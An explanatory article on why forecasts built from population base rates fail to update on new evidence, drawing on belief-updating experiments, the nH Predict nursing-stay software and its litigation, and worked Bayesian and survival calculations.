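# Forecasts That Start from Population Averages and Fail to Update on New Evidence About the Case

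## What it means for a forecast to update, and where updating fails

A forecast about one person usually starts from what happened to similar people. To estimate how long a patient will need in a nursing facility, or how likely a hospital patient is to deteriorate, a clinician or computer model uses the outcomes of patients of similar age, diagnosis and condition. Statisticians call the resulting figure the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs, or how long a course lasts on average, in a group of similar cases. This is a sensible starting point because little else is known on the first day. The problem arises when something happens to this patient that did not happen to most of the group, and the forecast does not change.

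Suppose a patient enters a nursing facility after an operation. Similar patients stayed 17 days on average, so the forecast is 17 days. That may have been a good forecast on day 1, but on day 9 the patient catches pneumonia. The 17-day forecast is now the prior, meaning the forecast before a given piece of evidence arrived. The posterior is the forecast that takes the pneumonia into account, and the revision is the difference between the two. The posterior from day 9 then becomes the prior for whatever happens on day 10. A static forecast is one that somebody makes at the start and never recomputes. A dynamic forecast changes during the stay because a person or software recomputes it from everything known up to that moment.

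He (2023), in *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis*, writes the dynamic forecast as a conditional probability, which in slightly simplified notation is

π(u | t) = Pr(T ≥ u | T > t, Y(t), D)

T is the day of the event being forecast, here discharge. Today is t, and u is a later day. Y(t) is the history of measurements on this patient up to today, and D is the data on earlier patients used to build the model. With t = 9 and u = 21, the formula gives the chance that the patient is still in the facility on day 21. Y(t) grows during the stay and eventually includes a pneumonia. The condition T > t also becomes stricter, because the patient's continued stay rules out the short stays that helped pull the average down to 17. So subtracting 9 from 17 does not give a proper dynamic forecast, even if nothing has happened to the patient.

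Changing D is also called updating, but it is a different activity. *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) uses "dynamic updating" to mean repeatedly revising a model with data on newer patients. The motivating case was the risk of dying from covid-19, which shifted as vaccines arrived and death rates changed. One method keeps the model's weights and re-estimates only the baseline hazard, the underlying rate at which the outcome occurs among people for whom it has not yet occurred. Another discards the old estimates and refits the whole model, and a Bayesian method combines the old estimates with the new data. In the paper's simulations, repeated updating performed better than a single update.

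A facility could refit its model every night on the latest discharges and still show 17 days for the patient on day 9, despite the pneumonia, if the model uses only what staff recorded at admission. Conversely, a model that nobody has refitted for ten years can recompute a patient's risk every hour. The terms for this are often confusing. BioMed Central's *Dynamic prediction models*, for instance, calls QRISK3, a British calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk, "static" because its data run from 1998 to 2016 and medical practice has since changed. That criticism concerns D, whereas the patient with pneumonia needs a change in Y(t).

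### How a forecast can score well without updating

The usual measures of accuracy can miss a failure to update. Suppose 100 patients are still in the facility on day 9, and each has a 30% forecast of still being there on day 21. Ten of them have just caught pneumonia. On day 21, 30 of the 100 are still there: 8 of the 10 with pneumonia and 22 of the other 90. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies, but they were far too low for the patients with pneumonia and a little too high for everyone else.

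Suppose that on day 9 the software had moved the pneumonia patients to 80% and the others to 24%. Calibration is about as good as before, but no better. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rises from 0.50, the level of a coin toss, to 0.62. It is the chance that a patient with the outcome had a higher forecast than a patient without it, with ties counting half. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, falls from 0.21 to 0.18, where lower is better. Both changes look small because nine patients in ten did not have pneumonia. Among the ten who did, the Brier score falls from 0.41 to 0.16.

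### Four points of failure

Between the pneumonia and the patient's discharge, the new evidence can get lost in four places.

1. Nobody recomputes the forecast. The software ran at admission, and its output sits in the record. The model might handle pneumonia well enough if anyone ran it again.
2. The event is not an input, or it arrives late. The software runs every night, but it reads only age, diagnosis and admission scores, or it depends on a code that a clerk enters a week later. Every run gives 17 days again.
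3. The event gets the wrong weight. The model takes in the pneumonia and moves to 18 days, when patients like this one stay far longer after a pneumonia. Or it overshoots, and adds weeks for a mild infection.
4. The forecast changes but the decision does not. The screen now shows a longer stay, while the discharge date or the approval of payment still rests on the old 17 days.

All four faults can look the same to a family asking on day 10 when the patient will go home, because the answer is still day 17 or close to it. But they need very different repairs. A better statistical model won't help if nobody reruns the forecast, and hourly runs won't help if the model never receives data about the pneumonia. To find the fault, an investigator has to check when the software last ran, what data it used and how old the data was, how long earlier patients with the same event actually stayed, and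 whether anyone reconsidered the decision after the forecast changed. All of these are worth checking because fixing one fault often exposes the next. For example, people can see how much weight the model gives the pneumonia only after the model receives that data.

### How people weigh new evidence

Giving new evidence the wrong weight is the updating failure with the longest experimental record, and those experiments studied people. Their results matter here because people usually have to make the correction when software doesn't. If the software still shows 17 days, a nurse or physician has to correct the figure by judgment.

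The psychologist Ward Edwards posed a classic problem in 1968, which Benjamin (2018) retells in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. One urn holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and a second urn holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random, draws eight red chips and four blue, and asks how likely it is that they came from the mostly red urn. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio (how many times more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other), which gives 97%. Edwards reported that most people intuitively answer roughly 70% or 80%. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips' worth of evidence, but 70% would be the right answer after only one red chip.

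In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave respondents a problem much like Edwards's hypothetical urns, with proportions of two thirds and one third. The median answer was 70%, while the correct answer was 94%. They also tried a sample half the size and another five times the size, with the same two-to-one split. The median was 68% for the smaller sample, where the correct answer was 80%, and 70% for the larger one, where the correct answer was 99.9999%. A tenfold increase in the amount of evidence raised the median answer by two percentage points.

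Edwards called this tendency conservatism. His rule of thumb, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), was that it takes two to five observations to shift people as far as one should. He mostly blamed aggregation, meaning that people understand each chip well enough but fail to combine the evidence from several. Aggregation can't be the whole explanation, because Benjamin pooled 16 papers with problems of this type and found that people move too little even after a single draw, when there is nothing to combine.

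Benjamin's pooled analysis also puts numbers on the error, using a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

If people reasoned correctly, c and d would both equal 1. In problems where both answers start out equally likely, the estimate of c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. With c at 0.20, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by about 1.7. For single draws, the average c was 0.70, much closer to the correct value.

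A year after their chip problem, Kahneman and Tversky reported what looks like the opposite mistake in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave 85 people five short personality sketches and said that the sketches came at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another 86 people got the same sketches with the numbers swapped. Each person estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The test doesn't require knowing how informative a sketch is. Whatever its likelihood ratio, the odds in the second group should be 5.44 times those in the first, because 70/30 divided by 30/70 is 5.44. If the first group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should give him 84%. On average, the first group answered 50% and the second answered 55%.

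One sketch, of a man named Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession. Both groups put him at 50%, when the right answers were the base rates, 30% and 70%. When asked about a man with no description, people gave exactly 30% and 70%, so they knew the base rate and could use it. A few uninformative sentences were enough to make them ignore it, an error called base-rate neglect. Warning people that the evidence was poor did not correct the error. In a related task, one group was told that predictions from such sketches were right about 55% of the time, and another was told 27%. The second group was less confident, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates.

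Benjamin argues that people can both cling to their prior beliefs and neglect them, because c, the weight on evidence, and d, the weight on priors, are separate quantities that both tend to fall below 1. The chip problems start at even odds, where d has no effect, so they can reveal only the underuse of evidence. The engineer problem varies only the base rate, so it reveals the neglect of priors. Across the pooled experiments, d was 0.60, which means that a base rate of 10% enters the judgment as though it were about 21%. Paying people did not reduce this neglect in the paid experiments, where d was 0.43.

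The neglect may also compound over a long stay. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people revise their beliefs after each batch of evidence rather than pooling all the evidence they have seen. If the one-shot weight of 0.60 applies to the current belief at every revision, the original base rate's weight falls to 0.36 after two revisions. Evidence from early in the stay loses weight in the same way.

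How far this applies outside the laboratory is debatable. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, revisited the engineers and lawyers problem and asked whether the neglect is general or depends on how people picture the problem. The base rate is relevant only to someone who believes the sketches were drawn at random from the pool. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, had people draw their full range of beliefs about a bag of chips as a histogram, before and after seeing some of the chips. Most people largely ignored the prior they had drawn. They neglected the prior less when the experimenters stated one outright, which is a modest argument for showing staff the base rate on screen. Howe and colleagues also measured base rate neglect and conservatism in the same people and found no systematic link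 between them, so you can infer little about whether a colleague neglects base rates from how slowly they update.

Whether people update too much or too little seems to depend heavily on how strong the evidence is. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism, the tendency to update too little, shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested much weaker evidence than earlier experiments had used. They showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks and varied the mix of suits to make the card anywhere from almost meaningless to nearly decisive. People treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong. Overreaction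 gave way to underreaction at a signal that should move a belief from 50% to 64%. On the fitted curve, a card that should raise a belief from 50% to 52.5% raises it to about 54%, and one that should raise it to 95% raises it to only about 88%.

Their explanation is that people can usually tell which way the evidence points but are unsure how far to adjust, so they make a moderate adjustment. The pattern also appeared outside the card task. Basketball fans estimating a team's chance of winning overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket has little effect on the result, and underreacted in the fourth, when it can decide the game. Prices in sports betting and stock-index options moved too much when the outcome was far off and mostly too little close to the end. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a later model in which inattention to one feature of the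 evidence produces the same pattern, though the pattern may not hold when people are inattentive to several features at once.

Pneumonia on day 9 fits the description of a strong signal whose direction is obvious but whose size is hard to judge. If the pattern holds in a nursing facility, staff will lengthen the forecast too little after pneumonia and change it too much after a poor night's sleep or one bad physiotherapy session. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments tested students, online volunteers and basketball fans, not people forecasting a patient's discharge. It also assumes that staff notice the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues concede that some signals may be so weak that people miss them, and so don't overreact to them.

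## A length-of-stay forecast in nursing-home care: nH Predict

American insurers use software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital, a forecast much like the 17-day one in the example. The company behind it, naviHealth, manages these stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Patients and their families have since sued UnitedHealth and another insurer, Humana, alleging that the software's estimates determined when payment for care stopped. Both companies say physicians make those decisions.

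People arguing about nH Predict tend to mix up two questions: whether the estimate changes when the patient's condition does, and whether payment follows the estimate. The public evidence on the second question is far better.

### What the software takes in and puts out

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former staff to work out how the tool operates. A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, and answers questions about daily functioning, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar cases in a database of 6 million earlier patients and returns an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing,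 it estimated a stay of 17 days.

UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists further outputs of nH Predict, including the patient's expected gains in functioning, the risk of a return to the hospital, and where similar patients went after discharge.

So the 17 days is a base rate for a fairly narrow group. Its accuracy is hard to judge, because naviHealth could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study comparing the estimates with actual stays. Earlier coverage decisions also affected the lengths of the stays in the database. Even an accurate average makes a poor cut-off date, because if stays were spread evenly on both sides of 17 days, half of these patients would need longer without anything having gone wrong.

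In 2019, nH Predict estimated a 16.6-day nursing-home stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited that estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. Medical notes from that month showed that she could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled in her favor. The forecast should have changed because she was still so disabled when the projected date arrived, even though the reporting on her stay mentions no new illness.

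The nH Predict forecast for Dolores Millam looks doubtful from the first day. When she entered a nursing home in August 2020 with a broken leg, her doctor had already ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks, yet the forecast was for a stay of 15 days. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying a couple of days after the projected date. She went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, which a judge later said the insurer should cover. Rerunning the model during her stay might well have produced another short estimate, since it had apparently given little weight to the doctor's order the first time.

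### Whether events during the stay change the estimate

The best-known statement on this point comes from Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former naviHealth case manager. She told Ross and Herman that managers wanted her patients' stays to come within 3%, and later 1%, of the projected days. "It doesn't take into account other comorbidities that may flare up," she said, and she asked what would happen if a patient had hospital-acquired pneumonia or Covid. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) paraphrased her as saying that the algorithm leaves out such conditions. But in the original quotation, "it" comes right after a mention of the target, so Lynch may have meant the target rather than the software. The paraphrase also lists comorbidities (a patient's other illnesses) among the missing factors, although Ross and Herman describe a case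 manager typing them in.

Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told Ross and Herman that nobody can know at admission what will happen later. Whichever Lynch meant, the forecast can reflect later events only if staff run the software again. Former employees said that naviHealth ran it while the patient was still in the hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. Their accounts mention no routine rerun after that. The second run could take into account pneumonia caught in the hospital, but not pneumonia caught later.

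The projected dates could change, however. Gloria Bent said that naviHealth gave her a discharge date for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, before the nursing facility's clinicians had evaluated him. She was given different dates in two later calls. It is unclear from her account whether a new run of the software or a person changed the date.

Susan Hagood's stay comes closest to the pneumonia example. In *Class Action Complaint*, the original complaint against Humana, Barrows and Hagood (2023) allege that she entered a nursing facility on October 26, 2022, and that low oxygen levels there developed into pneumonia. Humana refused to pay for her care from November 14 onward, saying she did not need a skilled nursing facility. On November 28, an emergency department found that her condition had worsened considerably and diagnosed pneumonia and a spinal infection, among other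 problems. The complaint's account of her stay does not include the software's estimate or the day the pneumonia began. The estimate may not have changed, or it may have changed without affecting Humana's decision.

Public evidence on whether nH Predict responds to events during a stay comes largely from former staff's testimony and patients' allegations. Anyone with access to the software could partly test this in an afternoon by entering a patient's details, noting the estimate, then adding a pneumonia diagnosis and running the forecast again.

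### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a planning aid. Its early estimate of the discharge date gives staff time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or find the patient somewhere else to live. Care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, also use it to help set the date of the next coverage review. They remain responsible for the schedule and can depart from the estimate for clinical reasons.

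At the review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician, called a medical director. Only a medical director can deny coverage, after reviewing the individual patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and, naviHealth says, without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth, and new medical directors train for 8 to 12 weeks.

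Several of Ross and Herman's sources support part of this. Former employees found the software helpful for understanding what care a patient was likely to need, and said the problem was how managers applied it. One supported its use because it aimed to get patients home sooner, since most want to be at home and are less likely to get an infection there.

Other reporting is harder to reconcile with the company's account. The medical director in Walter's case did cite the estimate when arguing against further coverage, although this was before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and her insurer was a different company. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained in internal messages that physicians were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A naviHealth manager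 told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

Critics also point to how often coverage ends on the projected date. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes Ken Drost, an 87-year-old recovering from hip surgery, whose insurer wanted to stop paying after 16 days, the number naviHealth had predicted. You would expect such matches under UnitedHealth's account too, because if the estimate helps set the review date, denials will cluster around the projected discharge even when every physician ignores the estimate. A better test would compare patients with similar medical records on the same day of their stay and check whether physicians deny coverage more often when the projected date has arrived.

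### Where the new evidence could get lost

If the former employees are right, the worst of the four failures is that new evidence about a patient didn't change the decision. Case managers knew that patients were still on intravenous antibiotics and recommended more days, but physicians overruled them. LeadingAge, a group representing nursing homes, told Senate investigators about a patient whose estimated stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past that. The plan did not cover the extra days.

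The former employees' accounts also suggest that the forecast may have been out of date after the patient arrived, either because nobody reran it or because nobody entered the new illness. We can learn almost nothing from them about how much weight the software gives a new illness once someone enters it.

By UnitedHealth's account, an outdated estimate cannot end coverage by itself, because a physician first checks the patient's current condition. But it can still do harm by causing reviews to happen too early. Suppose pneumonia on day 9 should move the expected discharge from day 17 to day 30, but the coordinator leaves the next review on day 15. The physician then reviews the case 15 days before the patient should be expected to leave. A perfect reviewer would approve more days, but if reviewers wrongly end coverage in 5% of such cases, a patient who goes through four premature reviews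 has about a 19% chance of at least one wrongful denial. Repeated reviews seem to happen. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review process could start again. naviHealth said repeat denials can have good reasons, such as the removal of a practical obstacle to going home.

According to a training document that Ross and Herman obtained, if a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers should reply that the projections used a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients, and ask why this patient would be any different. naviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence from the nursing home. If that was the aim, the question is fair, and pneumonia on day 9 is a good answer.

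### The 1% target

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%, according to the internal documents. One percent of Walter's 16.6 days is about four hours, and no nursing home could time a discharge that precisely.

But the document's target limited the variance "overall" rather than for each patient, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay 101 days in total. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target relied on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not govern any individual patient's care. Lynch said that supervisors held her personally to the figure and that the company fired her partly for missing it. The document listed the target among an individual case manager's goals, which fits a caseload average better than a purely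 company-wide one.

A caseload average still puts pressure on individual cases. One case manager in Ross and Herman's reporting had 27 patients. At 17 projected days each, their stays total 459 days, so a 1% allowance is 4.6 days. One patient who stays five extra days with pneumonia uses up the allowance for all 27, unless someone else leaves early. The 2023 figure also included "short stays," such as those of patients who quickly return to the hospital. This creates an odd incentive, because a patient with pneumonia who goes back to the hospital on day 3 takes 14 days off the total, while one who stays and recovers in the facility adds to it.

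Chance alone would make the target hard to meet. If the estimates are right on average, and individual stays vary around them independently with a standard deviation of 8 days, the total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9% of the projected total. A case manager with no influence over discharges would exceed the 1% limit about 46% of the time. To meet it reliably, case managers would have to get some patients out sooner.

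How much this discourages updating depends on whether case managers are measured against the projection made at admission or an updated one. If the original projection stands, every justified extension counts against them. An extension after pneumonia does not count against them if the tool is rerun and raises the projection. UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use the tool to deny care, and says that it evaluates clinicians on many factors. But any organization that scores its staff against a fixed forecast gives them a reason to disregard later events.

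### The "90% error rate"

Headlines often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The claim circulated again as breaking news in September 2026, nearly three years after it first appeared, prompting Potter (2026) to explain the case's status in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The number comes from the lawsuits and refers to appeals. According to Ars Technica, the UnitedHealth complaint claims that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. Barrows and Hagood make a similar claim about Humana "upon information and belief," a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know firsthand. Neither figure measures how far the length-of-stay estimates were from the stays patients needed.

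The figure also covers only denials that were appealed, and Barrows and Hagood say that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody has ruled on the other 99,800, so the overall share of wrong denials could be almost anything. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate overstate that share, but some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

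The 0.2% appeal rate is almost certainly wrong for nursing-home care. The complaint takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. Ross and Herman report that patients filed more than 227,000 expedited appeals in 2022 against Medicare Advantage plans' decisions to end rehab services. If patients appealed only 0.2% of these decisions, the plans would have ended services about 114 million times that year, in a program with about 31 million members.

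### The Senate report and the lawsuits

An October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites the report, though a footnote misdates it to 2022. The increase is serious, but it doesn't show the software's separate effect, because naviHealth's reviewers and procedures arrived at the same time. For example, Ross and Herman reported, citing employees, that separate naviHealth rules sent most rehab requests from permanent nursing-home residents straight to physicians, who usually denied them. naviHealth disputed that description and said it did not know its denial rates.

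The main lawsuit against UnitedHealth, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The remaining question is whether the company did what those documents said. The court could answer it without determining whether nH Predict's estimates are accurate or whether they change when a patient develops pneumonia.

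The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, which may clarify how managers enforced the 1% target. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported the deadline. But the court excluded the software's data, rules and source code, as well as the medical guidelines behind it. Without those, the plaintiffs' experts will find it hard to check how much weight the software gives to a new illness.

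The timetable has shifted several times. In the May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all similar members. She also set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. On September 1, 2026, she moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert disclosures to October 14 and told both sides to propose changes to the other dates (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on September 18, so the May dates may no longer hold.

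At the September 1 hearing, Elkins also let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had opposed the addition in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). One of their damages theories is that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the claims review they were promised. That theory also has little to do with the accuracy of the forecasts.

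The Humana case in Kentucky is progressing similarly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed in August 2025. In July 2026, the parties were still exchanging evidence before class certification, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

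### Medicare's rules on individual assessment

Before nH Predict existed, a judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing-home patients have a right to an individualized assessment of their need for daily physical therapy. The government could not let its intermediaries deny claims with blanket rules that no law or regulation supported.

In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied the same principle to algorithms. Under rules that took effect in January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans must judge medical necessity by "the circumstances of the specific individual" and may not rely on software that doesn't account for them. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must also review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it, according to KFF Health News. CMS told Ross and Herman that plans may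 use software to help predict a length of stay, but may not end post-acute care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient's condition.

These rules require the decision, but not the forecast, to account for a pneumonia. A plan can keep using software that shows 17 days throughout the stay, as long as a clinician considers the patient's current condition before the plan stops paying. The word "alone" in the rules is also open to interpretation. A physician who reads the medical record and knows the projected date has not relied on the prediction alone, and an auditor would struggle to tell how much the date influenced the decision. CMS said it would check compliance through audits and could fine plans or suspend enrollment. UnitedHealthcare said its practices were already consistent with the rules.

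UnitedHealth Group still cited the 2023 rulemaking in its February 2026 filing, but for a passage on the value of managing care, not for the limits on algorithms. CMS can amend the Medicare Advantage regulations (42 CFR Part 422), so anyone designing a coverage review will need the current text.

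## How far one event should move a forecast

Medicare's rules require a clinician to consider a new pneumonia before a plan stops paying, but they don't specify how much the pneumonia should change the forecast. The size of the change depends on how likely a long stay was before the pneumonia, and on how much more common pneumonia is among patients with long stays than among other patients.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

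Suppose a nursing facility looks back at 1,000 patients who were still there on day 9. Of these, 250 (25%) stayed past day 20. By day 9, 45 of those 250 (18%) had developed pneumonia, as had 45 of the other 750 (6%). Half of the 90 patients with pneumonia therefore stayed past day 20. If a new patient has developed pneumonia by day 9, the forecast probability of a stay past day 20 should move from 25% to 50%.

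Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages alone. Write L for a long stay (past day 20), S for a shorter one and E for the evidence:

P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) / P(E)

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall frequency of pneumonia:

P(L | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | L) / P(E | S)] × [P(L) / P(S)]

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

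Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% forecast has odds of 25/75, or 1/3. The likelihood ratio is 18% divided by 6%, which is 3. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives updated odds of 1, or a 50% forecast.

The absence of pneumonia is evidence too, though much weaker. Its likelihood ratio is 82/94, or 0.87, which lowers the forecast for the other 910 patients from 25% to 22.5%. If the facility raised the forecast for patients with pneumonia and left everyone else at 25%, its forecasts would be too high on average.

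The same likelihood ratio moves a forecast by very different amounts depending on the prior. In *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019), 43.3% of 5.6 million admissions under traditional Medicare had ended by day 20, so about 57% lasted longer. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a prior of 57% to 80%, but it raises a prior of 1% to only 2.9%.

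The usual labels for likelihood ratios are therefore a poor guide. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a grapevine disease, repeats a common convention that ratios of 2 to 5 produce small but sometimes important changes and only those above 10 produce large ones. The pneumonia counts as weak evidence on that scale, even though it doubles the chance of a long stay.

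### The expected number of days

Families and discharge planners usually want a discharge date, which requires a different calculation. Suppose that from day 9 onward patients leave at a constant rate of 0.125 a day. The average remaining stay is 1 divided by the rate, or 8 days, so the expected total stay is 17 days. If pneumonia halves the rate to 0.0625, the average remaining stay becomes 16 days and the expected total rises from 17 to 25 days.

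(This example assumes that nobody leaves before day 9, so 17 days is also the average from admission.)

The 50% estimate requires no assumption about how the discharge rate changes over time, but it ignores everything about a stay except whether it passes day 20. The 25-day estimate assumes a constant discharge rate before the pneumonia and half that rate for the rest of the stay. If the patient recovers and the old rate returns after a week, the remaining stay averages 10.8 days, for a total of about 20. The two calculations also start from different groups. The 25% prior covers everyone present on day 9, including the 9% with pneumonia, while the halving applies to the rate for patients without it.

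With these numbers, the results happen to agree closely, but with real data they may not. At a constant rate of 0.125 a day, 25% of patients would still be there 11 days later, and at 0.0625 a day, 50% would.

Wolkewitz, Schumacher and colleagues (2019), in *Estimands to quantify prolonged hospital stay associated with nosocomial infections*, made much the same calculation for 756 intensive-care patients in Germany, of whom 124 caught pneumonia there. Patients left the unit, alive or dead, at a rate of 0.0981 a day without pneumonia and 0.0812 a day with it. If those rates are constant, patients without pneumonia stay another 10.2 days on average and patients with it another 12.3, a difference of 2.1 days.

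On the day the pneumonia appears, the forecast should change by slightly less, 1.8 days, because a good earlier forecast would already have allowed for the chance that the patient would catch it.

A cruder method is to wait until everyone has left and then compare patients who ever had pneumonia with those who never did. This gives a far larger difference, 12.3 days, but it counts the time before the infection as part of the infection's effect. In the same model, this method would show 10.2 extra days even if pneumonia had no effect on the rate of leaving.

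The same mistake can affect the likelihood ratio. Patients who stay past day 20 have more days to catch pneumonia, so the facility must count only the cases that occurred by day 9. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies*, call this error immortal time bias. They suggest that treating a characteristic that changes over time as fixed may be the most common reason for invalid survival analyses.

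Pneumonia slowed departures from intensive care by about 17%, far less than the halving in the example. A 17% slowdown would move the nursing-facility forecast from 17 days to 18.7, not 25. But intensive-care patients are already very ill, and leaving the unit isn't the same as going home, so the German figure can't replace nursing-facility data. The constant rates are also an approximation. *Relaxing the assumption of constant transition rates in a multi-state model* (Hill, Lambert and Crowther, 2021) reanalyzed these patients and found that the rates clearly changed over time.

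### Time already elapsed is evidence

As the condition T > t in the formula from He implies, a forecast should change even if nothing happens except that the patient is still there. If S(x) is the share of patients who stay longer than x days, the chance that a patient who is still there after x days will stay more than y further days is the conditional survival:

CS(y | x) = S(x + y) / S(x)

*Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy* uses this notation for cancer patients, and "survival" has its ordinary meaning there. In a nursing facility, it means not having left yet. The 25% prior in the pneumonia example is already a conditional survival probability, because it covers only patients who were still there on day 9.

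The matching quantity in days is the mean remaining stay, E(T − x | T > x), which is the average number of days left for people still there after x days. How it changes as x increases depends on the hazard, which here is the rate of discharge. The three invented groups below all have an average of 8 days left on day 9, but their averages differ widely by day 20.

| Discharge hazard | Patients in the example | Mean days left on day 9 | Mean days left on day 20 |
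|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Everyone leaves between day 10 and day 24, at an even pace | 8 | 2 |
| Constant | Everyone leaves at 0.125 a day | 8 | 8 |
| Falling | On day 9, two thirds leave at 0.25 a day and one third at 0.0625 | 8 | 13.6 |

In the last group, no individual patient's rate falls, but the quick patients leave, and by day 20 about 80% of those remaining are slow. A slow patient is 7.9 times as likely as a quick one to stay another 11 days, and this likelihood ratio makes elapsed time evidence that a patient is slow. A patient from this group who reaches day 17 without any new illness has about 12 days left on average, while a static forecast would predict that the patient goes home that day.

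Dehouche, Viravan and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital length of stay*, built a model from 46,364 records at a large hospital in Bangkok. In the model, each patient has a constant daily chance of discharge, but that chance differs between patients. The fitted values for the pediatrics department imply that, on average, a newly admitted child will stay 8.8 days, while a child who has already been there for 9 days will stay another 12.7 days.

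In the rehabilitation department, by contrast, the mean remaining stay fell until day 20 and then rose. The department had a policy of limiting its average stay, and 144 stays ended on day 20, compared with 48 on day 19 and 60 on day 21.

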